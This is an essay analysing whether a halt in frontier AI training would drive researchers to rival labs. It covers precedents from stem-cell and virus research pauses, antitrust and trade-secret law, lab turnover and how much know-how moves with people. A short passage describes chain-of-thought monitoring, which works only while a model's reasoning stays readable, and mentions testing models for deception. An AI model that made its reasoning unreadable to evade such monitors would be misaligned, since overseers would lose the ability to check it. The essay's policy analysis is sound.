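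For *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) contacted 1,033 stem-cell scientists in the fall of 2005 to ask about their plans and got usable answers from 365. A few months later, Levine surveyed biomedical scientists in less contentious fields for comparison and got 1,029 answers. Among the stem-cell lab heads, 34% rated their chance of leaving their institution within three to four years at six or more on a ten-point scale, compared with 21% of the other lab heads.

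Stem-cell lab heads would have left at about 1.8 times the rate of the others if everyone who called a move likely had gone and nobody else had. That is close to the doubling in the table, but it is based on stated intentions, not actual departures.

Other results link this restlessness to policy. Stem-cell scientists in states that restricted the research rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher, after Levine accounted for age, tenure and other factors. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes a second article by Levine, which found that stem-cell lab heads were 1.6 times as likely as other lab heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11% of the offers to the other biomedical researchers.

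A job offer doesn't always lead to a move, and universities might have tried to recruit stem-cell scientists anyway because the field was fashionable. Only about a third of the people Levine contacted answered, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply. The addresses on scientists' papers suggest a smaller effect on actual moves. Moves abroad by people working on human embryonic stem cells rose briefly after the restriction, then fell again after the California vote. The rise was too small to rule out chance.

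Levine also asked lab heads what would matter most in choosing a new institution. Nearly 37% picked the strength of its network of collaborators, and 15% picked state funding for their research. If AI researchers are similar, losing good colleagues during a halt could matter more to them than the halt itself, which would make the threshold model more worrying.

A federal pause on some virus research came closer to an open-ended halt. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, those that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Epstein notes that the pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took more than three years. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial,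 High-Risk Virus Research*, the pause stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the affected scientists left, and 21 projects would be too few for a reliable estimate. One of those scientists, the bird flu researcher Troy Sutton, told The New York Times about a conversation with his wife in 2014, when he said it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, and opened his own laboratory at Pennsylvania State University in 2017. After long and unpredictable reviews of his later proposals, he stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments, saying "The cost of dealing with the regulations is too high."

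Sutton changed topics but stayed in his profession, and many researchers at a halted lab could do the same by moving to efficiency or safety work. But companies weren't offering virologists $300 million to continue their research elsewhere. A newer US policy may provide a better test. Infection Control Today (2026) reported in August that the government planned to end federal support for gain-of-function research altogether from mid-November.

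Short interruptions can also drive people out of science when their pay stops. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines delays in grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In laboratories with a single main grant, a gap of more than 30 days made staff three percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to end up not working in the United States. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect. Faculty members and laboratories with more than one such grant were unaffected, so the likely cause was that single-grant laboratories could not pay their staff. A rich AI lab could keep paying everyone, so its staff would have less reason to leave in the first month.

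### If several labs stopped together

A coordinated halt would remove some of the jobs that researchers could leave for. By Zeki's count, 39% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic or OpenAI. If all three labs had halted, those people could not have moved to frontier training jobs there. If Meta had halted too, the share would have been 60%.

The effect would be larger for pretraining leads, because few companies can afford the largest runs. In the earlier example, a unilateral halt made staying worth $10 million less to the lead, because a rival still offered large runs. If the rival has stopped too, that loss disappears. A bonus of a little over $4 million would then be enough to keep the lead from taking the rival's $40 million offer, even if the lab's shares fell by 30%.

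If rivals also halted, the lab's shares would probably fall by less, since competitors would not be pulling ahead. If the shares fell by 10%, the lead would stay without a bonus. A rival with no large training runs planned would also have little reason to offer $40 million to someone whose main skill is running them.

Any company that refused to join a halt would gain from it. If Meta kept training while the other big American labs stopped, it might be the only company in the country offering frontier work. It could hire many people who wanted that work, perhaps for less than it paid in 2025, because fewer companies would be competing to hire them.

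Start-ups outside the agreement might also find it easier to hire, because they could offer researchers the frontier training work that the leading labs had given up. This possible hiring advantage contrasts with a broader concern about competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest labs would entrench them just as others were trying to catch up.

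Other countries would be the hardest to bring into a halt. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Even at the normal rate of turnover, a lab would lose about 43% of its staff during a five-year halt.

The bird flu pause of 2012 suggests how such an agreement might end. Three of its leading researchers called for the work to resume, saying that the conditions for doing so "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. The 39 researchers and one new signatory ended the pause in January 2013, about a month before the US government issued its rules for funding such experiments. A country that finished its AI safety rules early might similarly press to restart before the others were ready.

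### Why labs can't promise not to hire each other's staff

US antitrust law forbids labs from agreeing not to recruit from each other, which would be a simpler way to prevent poaching during a halt. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, alleging that pairs of them had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements.

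Employees then brought their own case on behalf of about 64,000 workers, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. A federal judge rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too small, and in 2015 approved one of $415 million with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel. That comes to about $6,500 per worker before legal fees. AI researchers could claim far more. If a no-hire agreement cost 20 pretraining leads $100 million each, they could recover $6 billion, because US antitrust law allows successful plaintiffs to recover three times their losses.

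The law allows some limits on hiring when they are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Labs could argue that a no-hire promise supports a safety agreement, but they would first have to show that the safety agreement is legal. Customers are already challenging an alleged agreement between labs, though it may not exist. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four subscribers to AI services filed in September. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the supportive statements that the other companies' leaders made on the day Dario Amodei called for pacing.

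The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Similarly, a lab could decide by itself not to recruit from a competitor that had halted. But if several labs announced that policy in the same week, lawyers could use the announcements as evidence of a secret deal.

Government backing would reliably protect labs from antitrust suits only if Congress passed an exemption. Amodei has written that officials should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. But in a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court ruled that informal approval from officials did not excuse price-fixing. A Justice Department promise not to sue would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

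An antitrust exemption looks difficult to get. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together. The phrase "moat-digging" suggests the administration thinks they mainly want protection from competitors. Business groups are still debating whether an exemption is necessary, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put that question to a panel of contributors in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Even if Congress allowed labs to coordinate their training, the exemption might not cover hiring. To include hiring, lawmakers would have to explain why some of the richest companies in the world needed permission to hold down their employees' pay.

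If a law limited training at every American lab, the labs would not need an agreement with each other, and no American company could lure away a pretraining lead by offering a bigger run. The labs could still compete for the same people to work on products or efficiency, and companies abroad could still offer bigger runs.

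## How much know-how leaves with a researcher?

Because labs can't agree not to hire each other's staff, some of a halted lab's researchers would probably join companies that were still training. How much they sped up those companies would depend on what know-how they brought and how much of it they could lawfully use.

### Files, facts and skills

Some of a lab's know-how is in files, such as its training code, datasets and model weights. An employee with the right access can copy many of these in minutes.

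Other know-how consists of facts a researcher can remember, such as the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data and the best hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before a run, such as how much the model changes at each step. Knowledge of failed experiments is also useful, because a rival that knows an idea doesn't work at large scale can skip an expensive test. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code.

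Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

Large training runs require similar experience. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. But Meta had automated most of the recovery, and it reported that its engineers had to step in significantly only three times. As labs build more of this experience into software, they lose less of it when an engineer leaves.

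| What could leave | Example | What the law forbids | Could the lab prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | The scripts that run pretraining | Taking or using them | Often, from download and upload records |
| Specific facts | The share of computer code in the training data | Disclosing or using them, if the lab has kept them secret | Rarely, because remembering leaves no record |
| Tacit knowledge | Spotting the early signs of an unstable run | Almost nothing | There is usually nothing to prove |

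### What California and Britain allow

A noncompete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining a rival for a time. California has refused to enforce noncompetes against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has voided them even if the employee signed in another state. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are in California, as is much of Google's AI staff, so most of the people a halted lab would worry about losing could start work at a competitor the day after they quit.

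Employers have tried to get the same protection from trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Some American courts have accepted the argument, called inevitable disclosure, that a person who knows enough secrets can't help using them in a similar job. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying Illinois law accepted this argument and upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new job at Quaker for several months.

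California's courts rejected the argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a vice president of sales at the lock maker Schlage, had left for its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court refused to block the move, reasoning that the doctrine would impose a noncompete the employee had never agreed to. An employer in California has to show that someone actually misused its secrets or threatened to.

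Federal law is similar. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may put conditions on a new job based on evidence that the employee threatens to misuse secrets, but "not merely on the information the person knows". A pretraining lead who left a halted lab with only what they remembered could therefore legally run pretraining for Meta, but could not tell Meta the old lab's data mixture.

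Britain gives employers more power. English courts will enforce a noncompete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Employers can also use garden leave, paying someone to stay at home during their notice period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had noncompetes of six months for some British staff working on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used such terms selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to get out of their noncompetes.

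So the risk depends partly on where a lab's researchers work. After a halt, researchers at DeepMind's London office would move to rivals slowly, while those at Anthropic in San Francisco could move at once.

### What the court cases are about

Recent cases about AI companies' secrets mostly concern files.

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It accused Li of copying confidential material about its Grok chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* gives the alleged sequence: Li copied the data on July 25, the day $2.2 million arrived from a sale of xAI shares, and resigned three days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li's share sales came to about $7 million in all.

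xAI's evidence was unusually strong. PPC Land quotes its complaint as alleging that Li deleted browser history and system logs, renamed files, and then admitted the theft in a handwritten document with a criminal defense lawyer present. In September 2025 Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to give evidence against himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

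xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and lost. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026, having already thrown out an earlier version in February. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li had revealed secrets in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The ruling did not settle xAI's claims against Li. But it means that a company can hire people whom a competitor accuses of theft, and face no liability unless the competitor can connect the company itself to the theft.

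Apple has got further against OpenAI, in a case about consumer hardware rather than model training. On July 10, 2026, it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware startup io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple and was a vice president there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that the pair used its information to help develop hardware, got more of it from Apple employees during job interviews, and taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

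In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and that the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection. OpenAI has also accused one of its own former employees of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

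No court has ruled on whether Apple's claims are true. On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* quotes Davila calling Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken". Two weeks later OpenAI had to provide more details about its recruiting and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

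Both xAI and Apple complained about what candidates might have revealed while OpenAI was recruiting them. A rival could likewise learn from researchers at a halted lab who interview but never resign. If Meta interviewed 20 of the lab's researchers and hired three, it would have 20 chances to hear which approaches the lab thought promising.

Only one of these cases, that of Google software engineer Linwei Ding, led to a criminal conviction. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors showed that in 2022 and 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together on a large training job. Ding had copied the material into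 a notes app on a company laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped avoid detection. Ding was setting up a company in China while still working at Google.

A researcher considering a move would learn from these cases not to copy anything, but would worry much less about using what they remember.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

A halted lab that suspected a rival of using its methods would struggle to prove it, because it could not see how the rival trained its models. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, offers *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) as an imperfect comparison. WeRide, which makes self-driving cars, accused a former chief executive and a former hardware head of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. The difficulty was proving that AllRide's cars ran on WeRide's code rather than AllRide's own.

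Judge Davila, who now has the Apple case, granted WeRide an injunction. The evidence included how quickly AllRide had matched abilities that took WeRide much longer to develop. Such speed would be weaker evidence against a frontier lab. OpenAI and Meta each have many researchers looking for a better data mixture, so either could plausibly have found one without help.

Files were also at issue in the largest known settlement of this kind. Waymo, Google's sister company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 documents before leaving to found a self-driving truck startup, which Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, less than Meta reportedly offered a single researcher in 2025.

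### The three researchers OpenAI fired

A lab can fire a current employee without proving anything in court. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

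The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on.
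- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. By the letter's account, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says that the IT department failed to remove the access when asked. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

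They also deny leaking material for an article in The Information about how hard it might be to monitor Astra. Neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may have evidence it is unwilling to share, but because its accusation has no details, the researchers' detailed explanations are hard to assess.

Whoever is right, the episode probably made other safety researchers more careful about talking to outsiders. A current employee who breaks an unclear rule about what they can share can lose their job and unvested shares the same day, while a pretraining lead who resigns and shares a fact from memory at a rival is unlikely to be caught.

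### What studies of inventors found

Economists and management scholars have mostly used patents to measure how much knowledge moves with people who change jobs. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so if a company starts citing a new employee's old patents more often, the employee probably brought some knowledge along.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Almeida and Kogut examined citations to important semiconductor patents and traced the careers of the engineers who held those patents. Knowledge stayed local only in some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, where engineers often changed employers. Moves between nearby companies helped explain why it stayed local. So a halted lab in San Francisco is in the sort of place where know-how has long spread through job changes.

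Later work asked when hiring teaches a company most. Song, Almeida and Wu, in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), followed engineers who had moved from American semiconductor companies to foreign ones. The new employers drew more on the engineers' previous companies' knowledge when:

- the employer depended less on its own past technology;
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew;
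- the engineer worked outside the employer's core business.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a lab already good at pretraining would learn less from a halted lab's lead than a newcomer would.

Singh and Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) compared a company's citations to a recruit's old patents, before and after the move, with its citations to similar patents whose inventors had not moved there. Hiring raised the new employer's use of the recruit's earlier ideas by about 219%, roughly tripling it. But the recruits' own later patents accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed large for years. Recruits seem to keep using their own ideas more than they quickly spread them to new colleagues.

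Hiring may benefit companies in ways that patents don't measure. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012) found in Danish records of workers and their employers that manufacturers became more productive after hiring from more productive companies. The gain was equivalent to 0.35% a year for an average firm. That figure covers ordinary workers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of hiring a pretraining lead, whose decisions could affect a billion-dollar run.

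The best evidence on noncompetes comes from Michigan, which passed an antitrust law in 1985 that also repealed its ban on them, apparently by mistake. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to the others. The drop was about twice as large for inventors with skills specific to their company and for those in narrow technical fields.

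At a lab that would otherwise lose seven of its 20 pretraining leads over two years, 16% fewer departures would mean keeping about one of the seven. The effect on people who had signed noncompetes was surely larger, because the study could not separate them from people who had not. But noncompetes did not stop most moves.

### Do the findings apply to AI labs?

These studies mainly cover knowledge that companies chose to publish as patents, and AI labs rarely patent their best training methods. Hiring could therefore matter more for AI labs than it did for semiconductor companies, because a secret data mixture, unlike a patent that anyone can read, may reach a rival only when someone who knows it moves there. It could also matter less, because AI researchers share ideas in papers and at parties, and many have friends at several labs, so methods could spread without anyone changing jobs.

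AI methods also become outdated much faster. Semiconductor patents can attract citations for a decade, but a hyperparameter that was right for last year's model may be wrong for the next. Some know-how also depends on a lab's equipment, so an engineer who spent five years keeping Google's chips running would have to relearn part of the job at a lab that uses Nvidia's.

Labs seem to catch up with one another within months. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its method. OpenAI later said that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and just knowing that the approach worked probably helped as well. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), an older survey of 100 American companies, found that rivals usually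 had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. These gaps measure how soon others match a lab's results by any means, including their own discoveries. They don't show how long a single secret lasts, which nobody seems to have measured directly.

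### How leaks could cancel a halt

A rough calculation shows what a lab's secrets might be worth. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been falling by about a factor of three each year. Suppose a lab's methods are *L* months ahead of a rival's. If the rival learned all of them, it could reach the same performance with less computing, by a factor of:

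*3^(L/12)*

If the lab is six months ahead, the factor is about 1.7, so the rival would save 42% of its computing. If the lab is three months ahead, the rival would save 24%, or $240 million on a $1 billion training run. That is close to the value of Meta's largest pay packages in 2025, though a recruit would bring only part of what the lab knows.

Hiring a researcher from the halted lab would save a rival less as time passed, because the lab would discover less without its largest runs while rivals improved on their own. A researcher who left a California lab in the first week would bring nearly everything they knew while it was still current, but one who waited out a six-month British noncompete would bring few useful facts to a rival that had been six months behind.

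Losing know-how to a rival is a problem for a leading lab that halts alone. Its halt delays the most advanced AI only until the next lab catches up, so a lab with a six-month lead can delay it by about six months. If its former staff told the rival everything they knew, the rival could catch up sooner, which might cancel much of that delay. It probably wouldn't cancel all of it, because the rival would still need time and chips to run the training.

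A halt might add only a little to this leak, because labs lose people anyway. Suppose each of the 20 pretraining leads knows a random half of the lab's important secrets and tells a new employer all of them, which would be illegal. One lead would reveal 50%, two would reveal 75%, and so on. At the normal turnover rate in SignalFire's data, four leads would leave over two years and together reveal 94% of the secrets. If a halt doubled that rate, about seven would leave and reveal 99%. The halt would mostly make the leak happen sooner. The first lead would leave after about three months on average, instead of five or six.

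Tacit knowledge is different, because three extra pretraining leads could keep improving a rival's training runs for years, even if they never revealed a secret. The law also does least to prevent this kind of transfer. The gain would be largest for a rich company with many chips and few experienced leads, and smaller for a lab like OpenAI that already has plenty of such leads. A company could get a whole team of them at once through an acqui-hire.

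If a lab halted because a new method had made its models alarmingly capable, the halt itself would also reveal to rivals that such a method existed. Rivals could then start looking in the right area without former employees describing it.

### Safety methods move too

Safety researchers also take what they know to new employers. Korbak worked at Anthropic on using reinforcement learning to align language models, then joined OpenAI and helped write its safety strategy. OpenAI also hired Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI later fired all three.

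Before they joined OpenAI, the three also started a position paper by researchers from several companies on monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Monitors can check that reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but only while it stays honest and readable. Korbak and colleagues want every company to avoid designs that would make this monitoring impossible. A rival that hires someone who understands this limit can adopt it only if its leaders agree to give up whatever they would gain from unreadable designs.

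Some safety methods spread easily because they also improve products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior was better. Amodei's group continued that work at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. The technique made language models less likely to produce harmful replies and much more pleasant to use. OpenAI relied on it for ChatGPT, which set off the race that many safety researchers now want to slow.

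A pretraining lead's know-how saves a new employer money as soon as it works, so nobody has to argue for using it. A safety researcher who joins Meta from a halted lab may have to persuade managers to accept a delay or a weaker model. Safety researchers could still do a lot of good at a company that has few of them, especially since much safety work is already public and the company may mainly lack people who know how to apply it. But if equal numbers of pretraining and safety researchers left a halted lab for the same rival, the rival's models would probably become more capable before they became safer.

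## How badly would the departures hurt the lab?

When researchers leave, the lab loses the work they would have done, and their former colleagues may become less productive. The effect on colleagues is hard to measure because people often resign from groups that are already in trouble. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying eminent life scientists who died suddenly.

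They found 112 such stars and followed 5,267 pairings of a star with a coauthor at a US medical school. They matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so each death reduced their combined output by about as much as two to four coauthors produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

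The coauthors who lost most worked on topics close to the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. Losing the star's labor was not the main problem, since the closest and most recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the others. Coauthors of stars with good connections to funders did no worse than other coauthors. MIT News, describing an early version of the study, reported that the losses appeared only several years after the death. If AI labs are similar, a lab that looks healthy six months after its best people leave may still be harmed later.

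These coauthors were independent professors, though, while a pretraining team works together on one enormous job, so missing skills would probably hurt the team sooner.

People also seem to be harder to replace than equipment. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with the bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientists cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations and did lasting damage, while losing 10% of its facilities cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they attracted other good scientists. But modern research depends more on expensive equipment, according to an article on the LSE blog. Few fields depend on it more than AI. A halted lab would keep its chips, so it would at least have the equipment a replacement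 team needed.

### How much of a star's success belongs to the employer?

Research on Wall Street is more reassuring for a lab that loses people. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Professional investors had voted all of them into a magazine's annual ranking of the best analysts. In the year after changing employers, 46% did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

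The drop depended on where the analysts went:

- Those who moved from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one lost the most.
- Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up.
- Those who moved from a smaller bank to a bigger one often did not get worse at all.

Analysts who moved with their teams also did better than those who moved alone. So part of their success as stars came from the data, colleagues and systems they left behind at their old bank.

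A pretraining lead probably depends on an employer even more than an analyst does, since nobody can run a frontier training job without the lab's chips, code and monitoring tools. An analyst who changes banks still covers the same industry, and dozens of other analysts cover it too. But if a lab loses the only person who understands why its training code does something strange, the code might be of little use to whoever takes over.

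Some departures also make room for other researchers. *Lighting the way or stealing the shine?* (Kehoe and Tzabbar, 2015) found in data on 456 biotechnology firms that stars raised productivity but held back the emergence of other innovative leaders. *Can Opportunity Emerge From Disarray?* (Tzabbar and Kehoe) found that a star's exit disrupted a firm's existing lines of work but could open new ones. That might suit a lab that was already giving up its main line of work.

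### Labs that lost many senior people

Leading labs have so far coped quite well with heavy losses of staff. The table compares departures with later results, including scores on Artificial Analysis's index of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

| Lab | Who left or joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All eight Transformer authors had left by July 2023; Shazeer returned in 2024 | Led the field in late 2025 with Gemini 3 |
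| Google | Shazeer and Jumper left in June 2026, Dean in August | Matched OpenAI's best score in September and took first place in October |
| OpenAI | Sutskever, Leike and other senior people left in 2024 | Released its first reasoning models, then lost ground in pretraining; two points behind the leader in late October 2026 |
| xAI | All the co-founders except Musk had left by April 2026 | Beat Google's best model on one test of office work in October |
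| Meta | Most of the first Llama paper's authors had left by May 2025; dozens of expensive recruits joined that summer | Beat Google's best model on the same test in October 2026, but had none of the top six models overall |

Google's second recovery was fast. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 on September 30, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 on a revised index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. By then, Google had released both models only to selected users. It had presumably done much of the work on Gemini 4 while Shazeer still co-led the project, so the harm from losing him may not have shown up yet.

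After the 2024 departures, OpenAI kept its lead in reasoning models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, called its progress from o1-preview in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025 "incredible" in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. But OpenAI had been working on reasoning for years, and much of that work predated the departures.

OpenAI did worse at pretraining. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the gap to the company's focus on reasoning (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). The Decoder reports that some improvements stopped working as the model grew during GPT-5's development, and that Sam Altman admitted in a note to staff that Google had done excellent work in pretraining. Losing senior people may have contributed, but nobody outside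 OpenAI can separate the effect of those losses from the effect of the change in focus.

Meta took much longer to recover than Google did in 2026, despite spending more on recruits than anyone else. About 15 months after Meta's hiring spree, its Muse Wonder model scored above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. But on October 27, the top six models on Artificial Analysis's (2026) overall index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta had to rebuild a team as well as a model, and the new stars may have slowed some of the existing staff. Research on financial analysts by Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro, described in IESE Insight, suggests that star recruits draw resources away from lower-status colleagues, whose performance then suffers.

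All of these labs kept training and hiring, so they could replace the people who left and give new hires large runs to learn from. A halted lab's models would fall behind even if nobody left. When Argon appeared, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. The previous one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 on the index, 23 points below Argon. With a gap that large, a halted lab could lose many of its customers long before the loss of its researchers mattered.

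### Would AI systems fill the gap?

AI already writes much of the code at the leading labs, and it is getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, including choosing pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. A model proposed experiments for a separate coding agent to run and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, had the same coding agent and limits.

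The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score on each problem with less than half the computing. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. With only eight problems, the estimate is imprecise, and the model's computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.15-fold to more than fourfold. Still, a lab that lost a researcher who mainly designed small experiments might now replace much of that work cheaply.

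The lab would have more trouble replacing the people who run the largest jobs. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, and its results can take weeks. The strongest human researchers in TasteVal measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. That mistake, which wastes little on one chip, could be very expensive in a frontier run. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is often unknown in real research, and the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Four problems are too few to be sure of that drop.

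TasteVal also gave every researcher a problem, so it did not test how well they choose problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence on that by comparing research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to write. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI judged the agents' ideas that matched no human paper to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers that the agents had not anticipated.

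If agents run experiments well but choose projects badly, the few people who choose projects matter more. Every month or two, Chen and Jakub Pachocki ranked about 300 projects for a research staff of 500 and used the ranking to allocate computing power, Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on experiments. A director whose choices make that spending 10% more productive is worth $1 billion a year. If 500 researchers share the same budget equally, each directs $20 million, and one who uses it 10% better than an AI agent would is worth $2 million a year.

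Automation might also preserve some know-how. Engineers who use agents have to write down what they want, and the agents leave behind code, logs and reports. A successor, human or AI, could search those records for the reason behind an odd decision. But people rarely write down the options they reject immediately, and a director's judgment about which of 300 projects to drop may consist largely of these quick rejections.

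AI probably makes losing most researchers less damaging and losing a few research directors more damaging. This would be hard to observe during a halt, because a lab that has stopped its largest runs does not need anyone to direct them.

### A halted lab would need different people

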